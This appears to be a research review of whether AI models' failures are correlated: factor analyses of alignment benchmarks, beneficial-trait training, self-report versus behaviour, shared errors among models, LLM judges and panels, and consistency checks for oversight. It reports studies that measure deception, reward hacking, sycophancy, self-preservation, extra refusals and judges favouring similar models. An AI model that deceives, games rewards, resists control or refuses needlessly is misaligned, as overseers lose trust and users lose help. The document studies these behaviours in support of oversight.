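*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, such as honesty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. It used 904 scenarios in which behaving well has some drawback. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a business that spends $150 to win each customer and takes in about $60 from each. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber lost money for years, and then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. The model does well if it sticks to its objection. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass.

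The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities that would reproduce most of the pattern in such a table. For example, if pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in languages and history, a single number per pupil predicts much of the variation in their marks. Petrova and Burden used a closely related method, principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted combination of the 37 scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with that component.

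The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. Loadings were positive for 36 behaviours and highest for strategic deception, at 0.963.

Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-behaved models show less self-preservation. But a high score on these scenarios means that the model favors human control, such as keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that better-behaved models did slightly worse. With 24 models, a correlation this small is indistinguishable from zero, so the safest reading is that a model's general score does not predict its self-preservation score.

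Even random numbers would produce a first component of some size, but in random tables of the same shape, that component explained more than about 14% of the variance only one time in twenty. Chance therefore can't account for 60%. The loadings of particular behaviours could still change a lot with other models, because there are fewer models than behaviours. The 24 models also include four from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from Mistral, and models from one developer are not independent cases.

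Part of the common factor is general capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many ability tests, capability correlated with the factor at 0.72, so it accounts for about 52% of the factor's variation. If capability affects the behaviours only through this factor, controlling for capability would lower their average correlation from 0.54 to roughly 0.36.

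Claude was the main judge, and the effect of relying on one judge is harder to assess. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro regraded about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. Human ratings of 50 conversations correlated with Claude's at 0.84. All three AI judges rated Claude models more favourably by similar amounts, so Claude does not seem to have been biased towards its own family.

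These checks don't rule out a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that graded essays. When the models and two human graders used the same marking scheme, the more affected human showed at least as much of it as any model. A judge's agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that it scores each behaviour independently. The effect is probably smaller in Petrova and Burden's data, where each behaviour has its own conversations, but a model's tone could still raise its scores for every behaviour.

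### A weaker link among OpenAI's models

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of faults such as deception, reward hacking and sycophancy. It correlates the evaluations using the models' ranks on each one instead of their scores.

| | 24 models from nine developers | 13 OpenAI models |
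|---|---|---|
| Tests | 37 behaviours, scored in one way | 33 evaluations from many sources |
| Average correlation between tests | 0.54 | 0.107 |
| Variance explained by first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Upper end of what chance would give | 14% | 21% |

The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is small but more than chance would explain. When the OpenAI researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models, the average was nearly always between −0.019 and 0.029. The unshuffled average dropped to 0.063 after they removed the part of each score that tracked ability in science, mathematics and programming.

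They also predicted the models' ranking on each evaluation from the first component of the other 32. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.288 on average, or 0.165 with the effect of capability removed. Even scores on EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, did not correlate strongly.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the OpenAI models differ less in overall quality. Suppose a test score is the sum of a model's general quality and something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then

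variance of general quality / (variance of general quality + variance of the specific part).

If the specific part stays the same, narrowing the spread of general quality to about a third of its original size is enough to reduce the correlation from 0.54 to 0.107. In Petrova and Burden's study, average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, which are in both studies, were 0.25 points apart.

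Shared format probably matters too. Most of Petrova and Burden's scenarios came from the same tools, and all used the same grading scale. Many also require the same skill of noticing a problem and holding firm when the user pushes back. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in models' refusals of many kinds of harmful request, again within a single benchmark. By contrast, OpenAI's evaluations had many authors, formats and grading methods.

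*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these explanations because the models it analyzes come from many developers and were tested on benchmarks from different sources. With 134 models and only eight benchmarks, it also avoids the problem of having too few models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors.

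Testing models from many developers is therefore not enough to produce one general factor, which makes it more likely that the shared format and judge strengthened Petrova and Burden's result. The comparison is rough because these benchmarks mostly test refusals and use single prompts instead of conversations.

A factor can also raise a model's score on one test while lowering it on another. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), so a model that failed one of these tests was more likely to pass the other.

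### From average scores to single failures

A factor that explains 60.2% of the variance sounds as if one failure should predict the next. It hardly does. Each behaviour's score averages about 24 scenarios, which cancels most of what is peculiar to any one of them. The error correlation across contexts, which concerns single scenarios, depends only on how much the models' overall failure rates vary. In Petrova and Burden's results these rates run from 10% to 57%, with a mean of 36% and a variance of 0.017, so

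error correlation across contexts = 0.017 / (0.36 × 0.64) ≈ 0.07.

A model picked at random from the 24 has a 36% chance of failing a randomly chosen scenario. If it fails that scenario, its chance of failing another randomly chosen one is about 41%. The link may be stronger between scenarios that test closely related behaviours.

Even that small increase comes from learning which kind of model is being tested. Suppose model A fails 10% of honesty tests and 10% of safety tests, model B fails 50% of both, and each model's failures are independent of one another. Failure rates on the two kinds of test are then perfectly correlated across the models. But if an evaluator already knows that the model is B, seeing it fail an honesty test doesn't change its chance of failing the next safety test, which is still 50%.

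Psychologists have run into the same problem when studying people. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, fear and avoidance correlate positively across people. Within one person over time, the two are sometimes unrelated, and a few people are more likely to approach a situation when they fear it.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten language models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where the model scored higher on a knowledge test in that language, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The link therefore came from differences between models and between languages. A model was no easier to attack in the languages where its knowledge score was unusually low.

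To find out whether one model's failures occur together, researchers would have to record two kinds of failure in the same situations, or compare many copies of that model. Neither of the two large studies did this or tested whether more consistent models have more correlated failures. Petrova and Burden included consistency among their 37 behaviours, meaning that a model keeps to its positions across interactions and framings. Its loading was 0.71, so the more consistent models tended to behave better overall. That result concerns how often models fail, not how correlated their failures are. Each study reports one average correlation for a whole group of models. Testing whether consistency is linked to correlated failures would require a separate correlation for each model, along with a measure of its consistency.

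### Training some traits and testing others

Correlations across different developers' models may also reflect how much each company invests in safety. A company that invests heavily probably trains its models against deception, manipulation and privacy leaks, so the scores would rise together even if training against one behaviour had no effect on the others.

Jagadeesh and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained for the same amount on the usual data alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built from the training data, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the gains and three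 of the losses were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, since training on a narrow kind of good example improved the model's behavior in other areas.

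The choice of reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the conversations from the first experiment but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward.

Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals. The model trained on all 15 traits refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On prompts that neither model refused, scores still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average. But seven of the 20 measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 6 points. Among those 13, the gain was close to zero on two tests of deception and one of scheming, but 22 points on reward hacking in code.

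The experiment is much better evidence of a shared cause than either set of correlations, because it changed only the training. It is compatible with the weak correlations among OpenAI's released models, because one kind of training can move many scores together even if the released models differ mainly in other ways. But the evidence is about average scores, so the failures that remain could be scattered or closely linked.

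Beneficial-trait training may even weaken the link between failures. The researchers later trained two models to give bad medical advice: the beneficial-trait model and one that had not been through reinforcement learning. Health scores fell almost as much in the beneficial-trait model (by 0.26) as in the comparison model (by 0.33). But scores on three non-health evaluations fell by an average of only 0.10 in the beneficial-trait model, compared with 0.36 in the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, since the comparison model had received none.

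The beneficial-trait model also kept more of its good behaviour when prompted to act as a bad medical adviser. Its average score on health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The model that was more consistent under hostile instructions also behaved better, but the researchers did not measure whether the remaining failures were more correlated.

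### What models say and what they do

Asking a model about its traits is easier than testing its behaviour in many situations. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the answers can be trusted. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The models described themselves very consistently. Their scores on the five traits found in their answers correlated at 0.965 or more between runs.

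Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The ratings were most reliable for caution, but their correlation with self-reported caution was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed a sizeable correlation, at 0.40, and its margin of error included zero.

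The models' self-descriptions also depended on the form of the question. The ranking of models based on plain statements was unrelated to the ranking based on multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits. The models therefore had very high sampling consistency but did not show the same traits in different situations.

Models' scores on different questionnaires can correlate with each other but predict little about behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), models' sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, much as theory predicts for people, but had only weak or negative correlations with the models' behaviour in related tasks. A factor analysis of questionnaires alone could therefore find a common trait that does not govern behaviour.

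Both of these studies compare different models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each of 11 models with itself, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt. Each model stated its intentions for a specific task, such as how carefully it meant to play a card game, and then did the task. When both steps took place in the same conversation, stated intentions and related attitudes had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Answers to broad personality questions barely predicted behaviour.

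When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour held for honesty but broke down for sycophancy. A model that can see its earlier answers may simply act to match them. Assigning the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

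## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two models with the same average score may fail on the same questions or on different ones. Someone who uses one model to check another needs to know which, and can find out only by comparing their answers question by question. Several studies have done this for large numbers of models. They measure error correlation between models in the same context and link it to accuracy, shared origin and task format. None tests whether internal consistency increases this correlation.

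### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. They call their measure Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions it takes three steps:

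1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average the totals over all questions. This is the observed agreement, the chance that the models match if each draws one answer at random from its own probabilities.
2. Work out how often two independent models would match. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones, then with n options they match with chance ab + (1−a)(1−b)/(n−1).
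3. Calculate CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 0 means no more agreement than independence would give, and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions with full certainty and get 70 right. Both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on 16, including 8 where they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 64% of the questions, while independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%. CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. The error correlation is higher, at 0.33, because it counts all 16 joint failures whether or not the wrong answers match.

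CAPA also depends on sampling consistency. Two identical models that give the correct option 70% probability and each wrong option 10% on every question have a CAPA of 0, because all their errors are random. If both instead became certain of the same option on every question, their CAPA would be 1. CAPA could therefore rise because models have become more certain, even if they are no more alike than before.

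Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. The trend also appeared when the researchers used only each model's top answer, so the models' greater certainty does not explain all of it. The trend held in all 14 subjects of one test and in most tasks of the other.

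The cause is less clear. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training.

Goel and colleagues also doubt that a different architecture would make models much more diverse, though their results suggest it could help. They compared two Falcon models with Llama and Mistral models of similar ability. The Falcon model with the usual transformer design had CAPA scores of 0.17 and 0.16, while the one built on Mamba, a different design, scored 0.07 and 0.06. But they compared only one Falcon model of each design, so differences in training could also explain the gap.

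### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

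These percentages do not measure how often two models fail together. Two models could fail independently and still choose the same wrong option whenever both happened to fail.

The researchers then estimated how agreement on wrong answers varies with the features of a pair.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
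| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Accuracy mattered much more than company on Helm, but slightly less than company or architecture on Hugging Face. Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

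More accurate models might give the same wrong answers more often without sharing any deeper flaw. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option and two absurd ones. Weak models may choose any of the three, while stronger models rule out the absurd options and can only err by choosing the tempting one. The stronger models' wrong answers then match more often, even if those models fail together less often. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and does not account for some questions being harder than others.

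They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a different language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job. In a related simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models. Those models were more correlated than a random selection of models, so greater accuracy can be worth some loss of independence.

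### Judges and teachers

Shared mistakes distort the scores that models give each other. Suppose a judge has no answer key and accepts any answer that matches its own. It would get 80 of 100 questions right, and the model it marks gets 50 right. Both are right on 46, and they give the same wrong answer on 10. The judge accepts 56 answers, including the 10 shared mistakes, and rejects 4 correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. In general,

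judged score − true score = share of matching wrong answers − share that only the model gets right.

As this predicts, Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company or model family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the marked model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Preventing models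 from judging their own answers therefore does not remove the bias.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model trains on labels from a smaller one. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The small teachers, already trained on each task, averaged 79.2% accuracy. The large students averaged 75.1% before training on the teachers' labels and 82.5% after.

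Part of the gain came from knowledge the students already had but did not use, and part was new knowledge from their teachers. To separate the two, the researchers trained other copies of the students on correct labels. When those copies were wrong and the teacher was right, the teacher's student was right 42.2% of the time. When the copies and the teacher were both wrong, the student was right about 12% of the time, roughly what random differences in training would produce.

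Student models gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. This doesn't show that similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody yet has a way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

### What a panel's votes are worth

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to have several judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel's correlated votes are equivalent to.

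Suppose k judges are equally reliable, each vote's error has variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation φ. The variance of the sum is kv + k(k−1)φv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

v × (1 + (k−1)φ) / k.

The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

This n is the effective number of votes. It equals k when φ is 0 and 1 when φ is 1. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so adding judges cannot raise it above 1/φ.

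The nine judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On MNLI, they read pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The judges' average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same average correlation, five judges would have had 1.95, and no number of judges could exceed 2.6.

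| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choose the better explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choose the better reply) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions for independent judges come from simulated votes that keep each judge's pattern of errors. On the sentence tests, the simulation also accounts for how much people disagreed about each item. The real panels scored 7 to 22 points below these predictions. Weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that recovered more on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

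The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, and by a margin that could be due to chance. But picking the best judge requires correct answers to test the judges on. Someone without those answers would have done better on MNLI with the panel than with a randomly chosen judge, which would have averaged 67.5% accuracy.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label.

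Some of these errors may come from differences in how models and people use the labels. Where all nine judges missed the majority answer, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction". Such differences can't explain the even higher error correlation on RewardBench (0.44), because that benchmark has fixed correct answers.

Choosing judges from different families helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 effective votes.

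Kohli estimates that ten people would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tests. That figure is probably too high, because it is based on labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled answers, which hides any habits that particular people share. The same pool also defines the correct answer.

### When every model fails

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of judges fail together, which does not determine how often a whole group fails. In the table below, models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions under two arrangements of failures.

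| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | All fail | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in pairs | None fail | A and B fail | A and C fail | B and C fail | 0% | 25% |
| One shared failure | All fail | A fails | B fails | C fails | 25% | 75% |

In both arrangements, each model fails on half the questions, and each pair of models fails together on a quarter of them. The error correlation between any two models is therefore 0, and the panel has three effective votes. Yet the majority vote is right on one question in the upper row and three in the lower.

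*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same construction to show that pairwise correlations do not determine β, the rate at which all the models fail on the same question. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as voting or choosing a model for each question, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because it cannot be right when every model is wrong. A low β does not guarantee that voting will be accurate. When models fail in pairs, the limit is 100%, but voting reaches only 25%.

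Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. The best model got 83.6% right. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, or 2.3% when it used a separate correlation for every pair.

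With only 17 events, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Even so, the predicted rate was accurate for pairs of models but fell further below the observed rate as models were added, and it was about 2.5 times too low for the full set. A small group of problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern, because adding models doesn't change the outcome on those problems.

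When every model fails a problem, the cause may be an error in the answer key or the marking program. In a test on competitive programming, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems for which the marking program accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models tested failed the same 5 of the 63 problems (7.9%).

Multiple-choice tests can also make models look less likely to fail together than they are when they have to write their own answers. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without the options, all of them failed on 10, or 12.7%. Luck probably explains part of the difference, because if 18 models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 99.4% of the time. Five language models marked the written answers.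 Combining their verdicts more strictly raised the 12.7% to 24.1%, and combining them more leniently lowered it to 3.8%.

Mixing models helped when they were about equally good. Votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between answers from the same model. When the models differed in quality, the vote was usually worse than the best model in the group.

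### Copies of one model

Companies often run many copies of one model, and those copies can share all of its faults. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested such copies on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for what a hint means. The language models had to identify each player's convention from a record of the opening rounds. Every model read each of 250 games four times, and the researchers treated the readings as separate observers.

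The hints a player had received were the only evidence of that player's convention, so the table includes only players who had received at least one hint.

| Model | One copy wrong | Three copies all wrong | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
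| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with Opus 5.5 cuts the error rate of a single copy by about two thirds, but it cuts the rate at which copies fail together by less than half. Across all players, including those without a hint, three copies were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring sampling consistency. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player who had received a hint, the other three made the same mistake 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. All four copies were wrong about roughly 13% of such players with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Opus 5.5. Errors made by only some of the copies fell much further, from about 19% to 2.5%. Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on factual questions, where larger models mainly made fewer of the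 errors that varied between runs.

Most shared errors came from players who were hard for any model to read. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how often copies of a model would fail together if only the player's difficulty and the model's accuracy mattered. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 did not exceed this estimate, but copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as estimated. Teams of different Claude models avoided some of these extra shared errors. Their members were individually less accurate than copies of Opus 5.5, but the whole team misread a player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for teams of Opus 5.5 copies.

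Copies that consistently make the same arbitrary guess can also fail together. When a player had received no hint, most copies answered "A", the convention listed first. If the two conventions are equally common, a model that always answers "A" is wrong half the time, as is one that answers at random. But three copies that always answer "A" are all wrong at once half the time, compared with one time in eight for three that answer at random.

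Shared errors do harm in some tasks and help in others. If two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time, a task that fails only when both are wrong will fail 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared ones. A task that fails when either is wrong will fail 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Backup checks and layered safety measures resemble the case where both must be wrong.

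People also tend to be wrong about the same things. In three sets of human judgements, covering images, forecasts and emotions in video clips, three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

### Whether accuracy can stand in for consistency

A more accurate model usually has higher sampling consistency, but its remaining errors may vary as much as those of a less accurate model. More accurate models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have used similar training data, so a link between accuracy and correlated errors across models could have several causes.

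Accuracy and error correlation can also move in opposite directions. When Kohli had the MNLI judges reason before answering, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46, while the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the correlation unchanged. This only weakly tests sampling consistency, because the one-word answers may have varied little at either temperature.

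The link between consistency and correlation can be made exact for repeat runs. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the error correlations between runs of two models, and let r be the correlation, over contexts, between their chances of failing. If each run is independent once the context is fixed, then

error correlation between the models = r × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

This follows because the covariance of the two models' failures equals the covariance of their chances of failing. In Chen's comparison, the correlation was 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between answers from different models. If all the models repeated their errors equally often, r would be about 0.53 (0.42 / 0.80).

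Making errors more repeatable at the same failure rate raises ρ₁ and ρ₂. If r is positive and stays the same, the correlation between the models must rise too. But training can also change r. Suppose two models each fail on half their runs in the same fifth of contexts and never fail elsewhere. They fail together 5% of the time. Training then makes both deterministic without changing their 10% failure rates, so each always fails in half of those contexts and never in the others. If both fail in the same half, they fail together 10% of the time. If each model's half is random, they still fail together 5% of the time, and if the halves don't overlap, they never fail together.

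The evidence on which outcome is more likely is mixed. The shared preference for "A" in Hanabi and the matching wrong answers on leaderboards suggest that models often make the same mistakes. But Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the repeated errors of a Llama and a Qwen model, so many such errors may be particular to one model. None of these studies addresses framing, logical or dispositional consistency. Accuracy is an even poorer measure of these, because a model can answer nearly every test question correctly and still behave quite differently from one situation to the next.

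## Finding errors by looking for contradictions

Overseers normally need an answer key to measure how often two models fail together, but they often don't have one for the most important questions. Contradictions can reveal some errors without an answer key. If a model accepts both a claim and its negation, an overseer knows it is wrong about one of them, even without knowing which. This method may find fewer errors as models become more consistent, even if they are wrong just as often.

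### Rules that correct answers must obey

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions to find errors in models whose answers people cannot grade. They start with a rule that the correct answers must obey, whatever those answers are, and search for questions where the model's answers break it. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong.

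Their clearest example is chess, where programs have long beaten every human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, one of these superhuman programs, scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its scores for the original and the rotated or mirrored position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Stronger play reduced these inconsistencies only slowly, as letting the program search eight times as many positions cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

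Fluri and colleagues also tested whether fixing one kind of contradiction fixes others. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. Large violations on pairs of opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But they did not fall for reworded questions (12.5% before and 17.3% after) or for a test of conditional probabilities (58.8% and 68.6%). A model can therefore improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

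Passing a check is also weak evidence of accuracy. Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 would switch from refusing bail to granting it when they made the criminal record worse. It did so in only 5% of 1,560 cases. They think the model was this consistent because each case contained only a few facts, so it could apply a simple rule, whether or not the rule was right.

### A guaranteed minimum of shared error

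Gorbett and colleagues extended the method from one model to two. They define false agreement as both models accepting the same false claim, and they pair each false claim with a complement, a claim that is true exactly when the first is false. A model that accepts both claims has made a double acceptance. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one has made a flip, and its two answers are consistent but both wrong.

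False agreement therefore has four parts:

false agreement = both models accept both claims + only the first model flips + only the second model flips + both models flip.

None of these rates can be negative, so false agreement is at least as common as the first part. An overseer can count the first part without an answer key, because one of the two claims must be false and both models accepted it. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

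Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the overseer can be certain that both accepted a false claim in 6% of pairs. In the other 4, at least one model flipped, meaning it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. If both flipped, their answers look the same as those of two models that got everything right. If only one flipped, the overseer can see that the other contradicted itself but can't tell whether the consistent model is right.

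No calculation from the answers alone can guarantee a higher minimum. Gorbett and colleagues prove this by swapping which claim in a pair is true. This turns a shared flip into a shared correct answer without changing anything the overseer can see.

They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. Four sets allowed complements: short factual statements, yes-or-no questions about a passage, claims about whether one text follows from another, and claims about whether a film review is positive. The fifth covered common misconceptions.

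Each model supplied two kinds of checker. The text checker uses the probability that the model's first word is "Yes" when it is asked whether a claim is true, with no reasoning beforehand. The other kind is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity. A mass-mean probe compares the activity with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

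The text checkers were strongly biased towards "Yes", which makes two checkers share many errors and accept many of the same claims. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by making each text checker accept as many claims as the probe on the same model. Even then, on the three harder sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two text checkers both accepted were false, and the floor was 2% to 11%. For pairs of probes, 5% to 22% were false, and the floor was 0.5% to 5%. On the short factual statements, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false for every kind of checker.

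Over all five sets, two text checkers accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases, compared with 9.1% for two mass-mean probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Independent errors would produce an overlap of 9.3% for the text checkers and 5.4% for the probes, while correlation added a similar amount to each, 4.0% and 3.7%. The error correlation was 0.25 for the text checkers and 0.28 for the probes. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from labelled claims and the text checkers had not.

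### When the contradictions disappear

Gorbett and colleagues trained some probes on one claim from each pair and others on both claims. Training on both pushes a probe to give opposite answers to opposite claims. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of false agreement that the floor certified, and the second is the share in which both checkers flipped. In the remaining cases, only one flipped.

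| Checker | Questions about a passage | Whether one text follows from another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, uncorrected | 74% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 85% / 1% |
| Text, corrected to match mass-mean probes | 33% / 29% | 30% / 27% | 45% / 17% |
| Mass-mean probe, trained on one claim | 20% / 50% | 46% / 24% | 32% / 31% |
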